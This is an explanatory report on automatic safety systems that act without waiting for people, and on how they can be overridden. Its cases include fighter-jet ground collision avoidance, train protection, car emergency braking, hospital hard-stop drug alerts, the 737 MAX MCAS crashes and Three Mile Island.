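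SESAR tested this combination and found that it reduced the risk ratio by about 60% from the baseline. That was slightly less than the best of the other versions, but fewer aircraft received RAs. In some encounters where one aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet from another, it became clear within the extra three seconds that no command was needed.

Airbus has another function that acts earlier, on the traffic advisory alone. If an aircraft has almost reached its selected altitude when the advisory sounds, the autopilot starts to level off sooner and more gently, which can prevent an RA. Airbus designed the function for two simple kinds of encounter that produce more than half of all RAs in Europe, according to an Airbus speaker cited in a Flight Safety Foundation article.

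Pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but this automatic slowing does little harm if the advisory is false, because the aircraft was about to level off anyway and loses only a few seconds.

### Fighter jets that pull up at the last moment

The automatic action is far more violent for a fighter pilot, so a false activation matters more. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Some of these pilots are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Others have passed out because a tight turn drained blood from their brains, so a warning cannot help them.

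The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. The system takes the controls only when the path is about to touch the margin, then flies the escape and returns control to the pilot.

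The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, even though it was the system's purpose, because a pull-up at the wrong moment could throw a jet into another aircraft in its formation, and because fighter pilots often have good reasons to fly low or dive at the ground. If the system kept interrupting them, they would switch it off, and it would then prevent no crashes.

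To avoid interfering, the system waits until a competent pilot would already have acted. A jet diving at 30 degrees at 450 knots loses about 380 feet of height each second, and levels out after losing about another 600 feet in a 5 g pull-up. The table compares the heights at which different alerts must come, with a 200-foot margin and ignoring the time needed to roll upright.

| Response to the alert | Height of the alert |
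|---|---|
| Automatic pull-up | 800 feet |
| Pilot who reacts in 2 seconds | 1,560 feet |
| Pilot who reacts in 5 seconds | 2,700 feet |

A pilot who plans to pull out at 1,000 feet would hear either warning on every dive, even though there is no danger, but would never trigger the automatic system. If the pilot is still diving at 800 feet, something has probably gone wrong. The same detector is therefore much more reliable when a machine responds to it, because the machine reacts faster than a person and can wait for more evidence.

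Because the system waits, it has no time for a second attempt, and an error in the map or the predicted path could leave the jet too low to recover. A designer could add a larger margin, but in this example a 500-foot margin would move the pull-up to 1,100 feet and interrupt the pilot's planned recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives a more recent count of 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths, but neither percentage is a measured reduction.

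To count a save, someone must judge that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a case where this is easy to judge because the pilot was unconscious. It is harder when the pilot was awake, though the system acts so late that few pilots would probably have recovered on their own. A count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups, so it cannot show how well the designers met their first two requirements.

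The US Air Force extended the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and according to a report for the FAA, it is also feasible for small civilian aircraft. These climb much less steeply than a fighter, so in a narrowing valley the system might have to act while the pilot still had time to turn around and intended to.

### The warning horn that drivers cancelled by habit

Britain's railways had a form of automatic braking from the 1950s, but drivers could cancel it with one press of a button. Under the Automatic Warning System (AWS), a magnet in the track about 200 yards before a signal triggers a sound in the cab. A bell means the signal is green, and a horn means it is yellow, for caution, or red. If the driver does not press the button within about two seconds of the horn, the train brakes automatically. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale, because the machine acts unless the person vetoes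 it.

The AWS horn sounds the same for yellow and red signals. On a busy line, a train following another may pass a series of yellow signals, and the driver presses a button to cancel the horn each time. If a driver hears 100 horns in a shift and two are for red signals, the driver must press the button all 100 times but stop for only two. Pressing it therefore soon becomes a habit and is weak evidence that the driver has noticed the signal's colour, but it still prevents AWS from stopping the train.

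On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, on the line into London's Paddington station, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Its automatic warning system (AWS) was not working. The train also had automatic train protection (ATP), which would have stopped it, but this was switched off. John Uff's public inquiry found that the driver had missed two caution signals, and criticised the railway for letting the train run without a working AWS.

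At Ladbroke Grove on 5 October 1999, a driver leaving Paddington cancelled a warning that had worked correctly, passed a red signal and collided head-on with a high-speed train. The crash killed 31 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that the signal was hard to see and that low sunlight may have made the driver think it was not red. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The driver in the crash had only recently qualified, and Cullen criticised his training.

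The driver at Ladbroke Grove needed a system that would stop the train whatever he believed. If he heard the warning and thought the signal let him continue, a louder horn would not have helped.

### The price of full train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) calculates the highest safe speed at each point, given the distance to the next red signal or speed limit, and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. In 1989 a public inquiry recommended installing it across Britain. British Rail tested it on two lines but estimated in 1994 that a national system would cost about £14 million for each life saved, several times what the railway normally considered worthwhile. The government accepted that the money could save more lives elsewhere.

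The dispute ended in a compromise, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). Transmitters at a red signal trigger the brakes of any train that passes it, and another pair placed before the signal does the same to a train approaching too fast. Regulations in 1999 required the railway to install TPWS at the more dangerous signals by the start of 2004. TPWS is much cheaper than ATP because it checks speed only at certain points, but a train going faster than about 70 mph might not stop in time.

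Uff and Cullen accepted TPWS as a stopgap in a joint report in 2001 and recommended fuller protection for fast lines. By then, the cheaper system had weakened the financial case for the better one. Suppose ATP would save 50 lives for £700 million, or £14 million each, and TPWS would save 35 of the same lives for £250 million, or about £7 million each. Once TPWS is in place, ATP would save only the other 15 lives, at about £47 million each. The railway industry said it could not meet the inquiry's timetable, and full protection has since spread slowly as old signalling wears out.

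The US Congress made the opposite decision. In September 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people. A month later, a new law required *positive train control* on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. The federal rail regulator estimated that it would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits, but the law left the regulator no choice. Congress later extended the 2015 deadline, and the railways finished the work at the end of 2020.

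Positive train control has to prevent trains from passing red signals, derailing because of excessive speed, entering a section where people are working on the track, and running over points that are set the wrong way. A computer on the locomotive calculates the train's stopping distance and warns the driver. Like Auto GCAS, it intervenes only when necessary, braking the train if the driver has not slowed down enough.

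A needless automatic stop on a railway usually causes only a delay, because the signals behind the stopped train keep the next one away. It is far more dangerous on a road, where the following driver may be only a second or two behind.

### Cars that warn and cars that brake

*Forward collision warning* alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) also applies the brakes. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported that cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars with neither system, while cars with both did so 50% less often. For every 100 such crashes without either system, there would be 73 with the warning and 50 with both, so automatic braking prevented nearly a third of the crashes that remained after the warning.

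*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, used much more recent data. It linked information on 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states and put the reduction from AEB at 49%. The figure rose from 46% for the 2015 to 2017 models to 52% for the 2021 to 2023 models. All the cars with AEB also had the warning, so the 49% is the effect of both. Too few new cars had only the warning to study it separately.

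The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared the number of times cars ran into another vehicle with the number of times another vehicle ran into them from behind.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second. After adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and vehicle type, PARTS estimated that it was 49% lower.

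This method works well if AEB has no effect on how often a car is struck from behind. But needless braking could cause such crashes, which would raise the number in the middle column for cars with AEB, lower their ratio and make AEB look better than it is. If AEB made a car 5% more likely to be struck from behind, for example, the true reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead would be about 46%, and the extra crashes from behind would offset part of that. A small effect of this kind would not cancel the benefit, but we can't conclude from the 49% that unwanted braking is harmless.

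The same study compares warnings with automatic action more directly for cars that leave the road. Lane departure warning alone reduced these crashes by an estimated 2%, which was not statistically significant. Adding a system that steers the car back into its lane brought the reduction to 5%. Both effects are small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of automatic steering remains uncertain. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by a modest 9%.

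Automatic action brings a large benefit only if the machine can detect the danger and respond effectively. Braking for a car straight ahead meets both conditions more often than steering for a faded lane marking or braking for a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment. Automatic emergency braking was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on bends, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle.

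### Braking for no cause

UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the United States apply to new cars, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking whenever the system can predict the collision early enough. The most common reaction time in the data described earlier is 1.07 seconds, so the car will brake before many drivers can respond to the warning. A longer gap would let more drivers brake for themselves but would also cause more false warnings.

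The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid automatic braking when a driver would not see a collision coming. They have to consider situations that a sensor can misread, such as turning in front of a stopped oncoming car or passing a stationary object on a bend.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, has two track tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either test.

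A system that passes these tests could still brake without cause on the road. Suppose a car passes 200 harmless objects a day, such as signs, bridges and parked cars, and brakes for one in a million of them. Its driver would experience a false activation about once in 14 years. Ten million such cars would produce about 730,000 false activations a year. No practical number of track tests could distinguish that rate from one ten times higher, so regulators also need data from cars in use.

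Some of these activations could cause a crash. Suppose a car at 60 mph brakes at 0.9 g with a heavy truck two seconds (176 feet) behind it. The truck driver reacts in 1.07 seconds, and the truck can brake at only 0.5 g. The car stops in about 134 feet, but the truck needs about 335 feet, so it hits the car at nearly 20 mph.

Automatic systems on trucks can also brake when there is no obstacle. *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for American truckers, reports complaints that systems had reacted to the shadow of an overpass and to guardrails on a curve. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of false braking. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. The 18 complaints show that the problem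 exists but not how common it is, since many drivers never report a brief, harmless activation.

As published in 2024, FMVSS 127 requires cars and other light vehicles to have both forward collision warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). The systems must work at up to 90 mph, and the original deadline for major carmakers was September 2029. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

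On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says the systems in 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the danger of unexpected braking. Despite the announcement's title, the change is only a proposal until NHTSA issues a final rule.

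The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it hard to understand when the same government department was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA notes that almost all new light vehicles already have automatic emergency braking. The delay would mainly affect how well the systems must perform at high speed and in the dark, where they could prevent more deaths but where a false activation could also do the most damage.

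## What happened when hospitals turned warnings into hard stops?

Doctors usually have minutes or hours to reconsider a drug order, but they dismiss most of the warnings they see, so some hospitals have made their software block dangerous orders. In the best test of this, a blocking alert changed far more orders than a pharmacist's phone call did, but it also left four patients without drugs they needed.

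Ordering software checks each new prescription against the patient's record. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes alerts that interrupt the order when a doctor selects a drug that could interact with one the patient already takes. These alerts explain the possible harm and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. Other alerts warn of allergies, duplicate prescriptions, unusual doses or drugs that may be unsafe for someone with weak kidneys.

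A *soft stop* is an advisory alert that the doctor can dismiss, usually with a click or by entering a reason. The doctor may need a third party, such as a pharmacist, to get past a *hard stop*. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more loosely, counting any alert that demands a response as a hard stop, even if the doctor can then continue. A study that uses this definition may provide little evidence about binding alerts.

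### Why doctors override most drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) still describes override rates above 90%. But an override may be the right decision, so researchers also ask pharmacists or doctors to judge a sample of overrides. The next table uses figures from one intensive-care study in the review, and its last column combines the other two.

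| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 84% | 83% | 14% |
| Drug interaction | 92% | 82% | 17% |
| Kidney function | 97% | 88% | 12% |
| Dose | 97% | 44% | 54% |

Doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, but the reviewer judged most of the kidney overrides appropriate and fewer than half of the dose overrides. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference.

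The judgements also depend on who sets the criteria. In another intensive-care study from the same period, reviewers judged 89% of dose overrides appropriate, not 44%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each research team had written its own criteria.

The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Many of these alerts are nuisance alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in one hospital's system were correct about the drug, but many were not relevant to the patient.

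Doctors can override alerts selectively when they know something the alerts don't take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% for everyone else, calculated from the study's counts. Earlier use does not prove that the drug is safe, but the doctors were not dismissing every alert by reflex.

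Some overrides put patients at risk. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides over three years. Almost all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most of those involving kidney function or the patient's age were not. Poly and colleagues also list five studies of harm from drugs, all of which found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

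### A randomised trial of a blocking alert

Patients are much more likely to bleed if they take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial published in 2010 that tested whether a blocking alert would stop clinicians from prescribing the two together.

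The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. When clinicians in the control group ordered both drugs, pharmacists phoned to warn them of the risk, which was the hospitals' usual practice. Clinicians in the other group saw a pop-up message that the software could not process the order.

Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They had to either phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts.

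The trial counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. For the control group, the 10 minutes started when an alert would have appeared.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced the odds of reordering by 88%. The effect was largest in the first three months and then steadily shrank, though the groups still differed at the end.

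The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment had suffered, and found four in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin one and three days late. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

The hospitals' ethics board nevertheless ended the trial in February 2007, after six months. The board had originally doubted that the trial was ethical because it was sure the alert would work and worried about the patients whose doctors would not receive it.

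Few studies test the effect of making an alert binding so directly. Most compare an alert with no alert, or one year with the next, when staff and patients may also have changed. This trial compared a block with a warning clinicians could ignore, for the same two drugs, in the same hospitals and over the same months. However, the control group's warning came by phone, so the trial did not compare a hard stop with a soft stop on the screen. A pharmacist might also have called after the 10 minutes were up, which would make the phone calls look less effective than they were.

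The trial counted it as a desired response if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. A clinician who was interrupted and forgot about the order would also meet that definition, so the trial could count the start of a harmful delay as a success.

#### Did the alert do more good than harm?

If clinicians in the alert group had behaved like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. In fact, 111 did, so the block changed the outcome of about 85 alerts, or 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. By the earlier comparison of harms, the alert was worthwhile only if an average delay did less than 21 times as much harm as an average order that the block prevented.

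Nobody knows whether it did. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require checking the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs to see how many bled. David Bates, a Boston doctor who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought that for patients with certain serious infections, going without the best antibiotic was more dangerous than taking it with warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

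### Why a hospital is different from a cockpit

A TCAS command ends once the aircraft have passed each other, but a blocked prescription leaves the patient untreated until somebody completes the order. The clinicians in the trial also had more time to respond than pilots do. Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians became distracted and never phoned the pharmacist.

The argument that people have too little time to decide therefore does little to justify a hard stop on a prescription. The better argument is that clinicians dismiss important warnings along with trivial ones. Since there is usually time for a second opinion, a hospital can require one without making the alert final.

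Patients also differ more than airliners do, so a rule against combining two drugs will be wrong for some of them. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals still received both warfarin and the antibiotic, sometimes for good reason, as in some patients with HIV.

The harm from a wrong block depends heavily on how the exemption works. Suppose a hard stop blocks 1,000 orders, and the patient needs the drug in 50 of those cases. If each exemption requires a five-minute phone call, the 50 calls take about four hours of staff time. If doctors forget one call in ten until the next day, five patients also go a day without a drug they need. A hospital could prevent most of those delays by having the software notify the pharmacist automatically.

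Strom favoured a simpler exemption process and very sparing use of hard stops. His example of a suitable case was a doctor ordering isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The danger is severe, and delaying acne treatment does little harm.

### Do hard stops work better than soft ones?

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Health outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and process measures, such as which tests doctors ordered, improved in 88%. But a hard stop can look effective in such a study even if a soft stop would have worked just as well.

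Only four of the studies compared hard stops with advisory alerts, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Hard stops did better in three, including one in which they saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, where alerts reminded staff to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. No study compared how often patients were harmed under each. Eleven of the 32 articles reported unintended consequences, such as delays to care and staff avoiding the part of the software that contained the hard stop.

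Later reviews support alerts in general more than hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies. It improved in 89% of non-randomised studies but 62% of randomised trials, so weaker methods may have exaggerated the benefit. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. All four studies of alerts that never interrupted the doctor found better prescribing, but four studies are too few to show that interruption is unnecessary.

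Alerts seem less effective at stopping low-value care. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to reduce things like unnecessary tests and antibiotics.

In August 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reported how often three levels of alert stopped a questionable prescription at a specialist hospital.

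| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

The differences are very large, but the levels covered different problems. The study recommends the mandatory level for drugs that a patient must not take and reminders for low-risk matters. Doctors would have more reason to ignore those reminders anyway. The warnings also stopped about 37,000 prescriptions, 11 times as many as the mandatory alerts, because there were many more warnings. The figures do not show how many of the stopped prescriptions the patients needed.

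### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse enters. Many pumps have a drug library with two dose limits for each drug. The nurse can exceed the soft limit by confirming the dose, but if the dose is above the hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a lower dose.

Suppose patients normally receive 5 to 15 units of a drug an hour, and the hospital sets the soft limit at 20 and the hard limit at 40. A nurse who means to enter 12 but types 120 cannot start the pump. A nurse who deliberately enters 22 for an unusual patient can confirm the rate and continue. A nurse who types 15 instead of 12 gets no alert.

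The hard limit can be binding because it is so far above any dose a patient is likely to need that nearly every alert is correct. However, it misses smaller errors. Ordering software can apply the same principle. Amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, comes in a conventional form and in fat-based forms that doctors prescribe in larger doses, and confusing them can be fatal. A hospital can block any order for the conventional form above 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which prevents a massive overdose but does not ensure that the dose is right.

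A limit can only check the numbers entered into the pump. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 154 kilograms when it is 154 pounds (70 kilograms), the pump will deliver 2.2 times the intended dose, while the dose per kilogram on its screen looks normal. A hard limit can also be too low for a very sick patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. The nurse may then switch the pump to a general mode that doesn't use the drug library, which removes its protection against other errors too.

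### How staff get around a hard stop

Staff who cannot override an alert may look for a *workaround*, a way to finish the task without meeting the condition the software is meant to enforce. For example, nurses scan barcodes to check that a drug matches the patient's wristband. Advisory Board (2019) recounts the experience of a nurse named Brown, whose hospital introduced such a system. Some drugs arrived with a wrong barcode or none, wristbands were hard to scan, and scanning disturbed sleeping patients. Nurses also had to record each drug twice because the scanning software did not work with the patient records. Some nurses began scanning copies of patients' barcodes, which satisfied the software without confirming that the right patient was in the bed.

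TechTarget describes similar behaviour among doctors. In one study from the Yale review, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a standard form. They did not record it more often, and some said they avoided the form because of the hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the alert threshold. Many doctors who had to complete a pain assessment chose the fastest way to finish it, even when this produced contradictory records.

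Entering false information to get around a hard stop can be more dangerous than overriding a warning. A doctor who overrides a warning may leave a reason that a pharmacist can check, but a false entry misleads anyone who later reads the record. False entries also make the hard stop look successful, because the number of dangerous orders appears to fall.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that staff often use workarounds to keep patients safe or to provide care efficiently, and that a workaround is sometimes better than the official procedure. But if nobody reports it, the hospital cannot fix the original problem or adopt the better method. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) summarises advice to involve doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops. They are likely to know which patients will need an exemption and whether anyone will be available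 overnight to grant it.

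## What happens when a binding system is wrong, and who can override it?

When a hospital's hard stop wrongly blocks a prescription, the doctor usually has time to phone a pharmacist. An airline crew whose aircraft keeps diving for no visible reason may have only minutes to find the cause while struggling to stay in the air. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews failed to stop a wrong automatic action. People need a way to override a binding system, but they can also use that override to stop a correct action, as operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant easily did.

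### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted automatically and displayed no message to the pilots.

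On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS used only one sensor on each flight, in this case the left. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain could reverse this with an electric trim switch on his control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch.

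The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up each time. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Because MCAS activated repeatedly, small shortfalls in a pilot's corrections added up. MCAS could tilt the tail 2.5 degrees at a time, and the tail had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each movement, the tail would be 1 degree out of position after the first cycle and 2 degrees after the second, and the third activation would take it to its limit. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and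 the aircraft still descended.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. This crew found the right remedy, using two cutout switches to disconnect the tail's electric motor, which stopped MCAS. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, and the switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which suggests that they had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

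### What Boeing assumed about the crew

Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, a grade that permits about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. In doing so, it assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the tail 0.81 degrees, about a third of the movement in a full activation. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the trim switch until the first 10-second activation was over.

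Pulling back on the control column was reasonable because on a 737 this normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was operating. Boeing also did not expect crews to encounter MCAS in normal flight, so it left the system out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react when the tail moved, but left out the false stall warning and the messages about conflicting speeds and altitudes that a real sensor fault would also cause. KNKT found that the tests also never let the tail move the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully reverse the tail's movement each time.

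A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, but MCAS still activated 12 times. The captain overrode it successfully with the cutout switches, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use them, more than 70 times as long as the assumed response.

The sensor rarely failed. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings on 737s, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours over 17 years, or about one per 10 million hours. But at that rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year would have about one such failure every year. KNKT's estimate for the MAX, based on a single failure in a small fleet, is ten times higher. At either rate, some aircraft was bound to have a sensor failure, so the MAX needed to be safe after one.

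### False data from one unit in three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Its flight computers compared angle-of-attack readings from three independent units. One unit began sending brief false values, and two minutes later, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers responded to them by pitching the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

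The computers normally averaged the data from the first two units. If either differed greatly from the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data. This worked for a single spike, but when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, some of the false data got through.

There were therefore enough sensors, but the software combined their readings in a way that could let a spike from one unit distort the result. If the true angle is 2 degrees and one of the first two units reports 50, their average is 26 degrees, while the middle value of all three units is still 2. A rule that always used the middle value would have excluded any spike from a single unit.

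An override could not have prevented the first dive, since a pilot takes longer than two seconds to understand and respond to an unexpected movement. The crew had more time before the second, milder dive, which came 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. But they were dealing with many warnings, most of them false, and the faulty unit was marking its false air data as valid. Only shutting the unit down would have stopped it from doing so.

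The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had affected an aircraft's path. That rate is within what regulators accept for a failure this severe. Failures within the accepted rate can still hurt people, so reducing the harm they cause is worthwhile. At least 60 passengers were seated with seat belts unfastened, and injuries were more common and more severe among people who were not strapped in.

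### The easy override at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor circuit. About two minutes after the trouble began, the emergency pumps correctly started by themselves and forced in more water.

The operators believed there was already too much water in the reactor. Their gauge measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and that level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. Their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely. A light on the control panel had also gone out, which they took to mean that the relief valve was closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Within a few minutes they shut off one of the two emergency pumps and cut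 the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, a fraction of what it was designed to supply.

More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

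A stiffer switch would probably not have helped, because these operators meant to reduce the flow, and protective covers and extra force prevent slips, such as bumping the wrong control. The operators needed a gauge that showed whether the reactor had enough water, or a rule that tied the override to such a reading. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of this design to keep the pumps running until the plant met listed conditions, including coolant at least 50°F below its boiling point.

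The operators' mistake also had causes that others could have addressed. Eighteen months earlier, the crew of a similar plant in Ohio had cut back emergency cooling after the same kind of valve stuck open. That reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wanted the company to warn operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

### Limiting what a wrong action can do

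FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply as separate safety issues, but each made the others worse. A second sensor could have exposed the false reading, and a limit on repeated commands or total trim would have made it less dangerous.

Boeing changed all three. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the system now switches off if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, so switching MCAS off works only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system the aircraft cannot do without needs a third source of data, and the Qantas accident shows that the software must also use that data well.

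The FAA explains that once the new MCAS has acted on a high angle of attack, it cannot act again until the angle drops below the threshold. A sensor permanently stuck at a high value can therefore trigger only one nose-down push, however often the pilots use their trim switch. AVweb reports that the FAA also required a limit on the total nose-down trim.

A designer has to weigh any limit on a system's power against the system's purpose. The original MCAS could move the tail only 0.6 degrees at a time, and Boeing raised this to 2.5 after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speed. The change cut the number of uncorrected activations needed to reach the tail's limit from seven to two. If a system needs enough power to do serious harm when it is wrong, the designer needs better evidence before letting it act.

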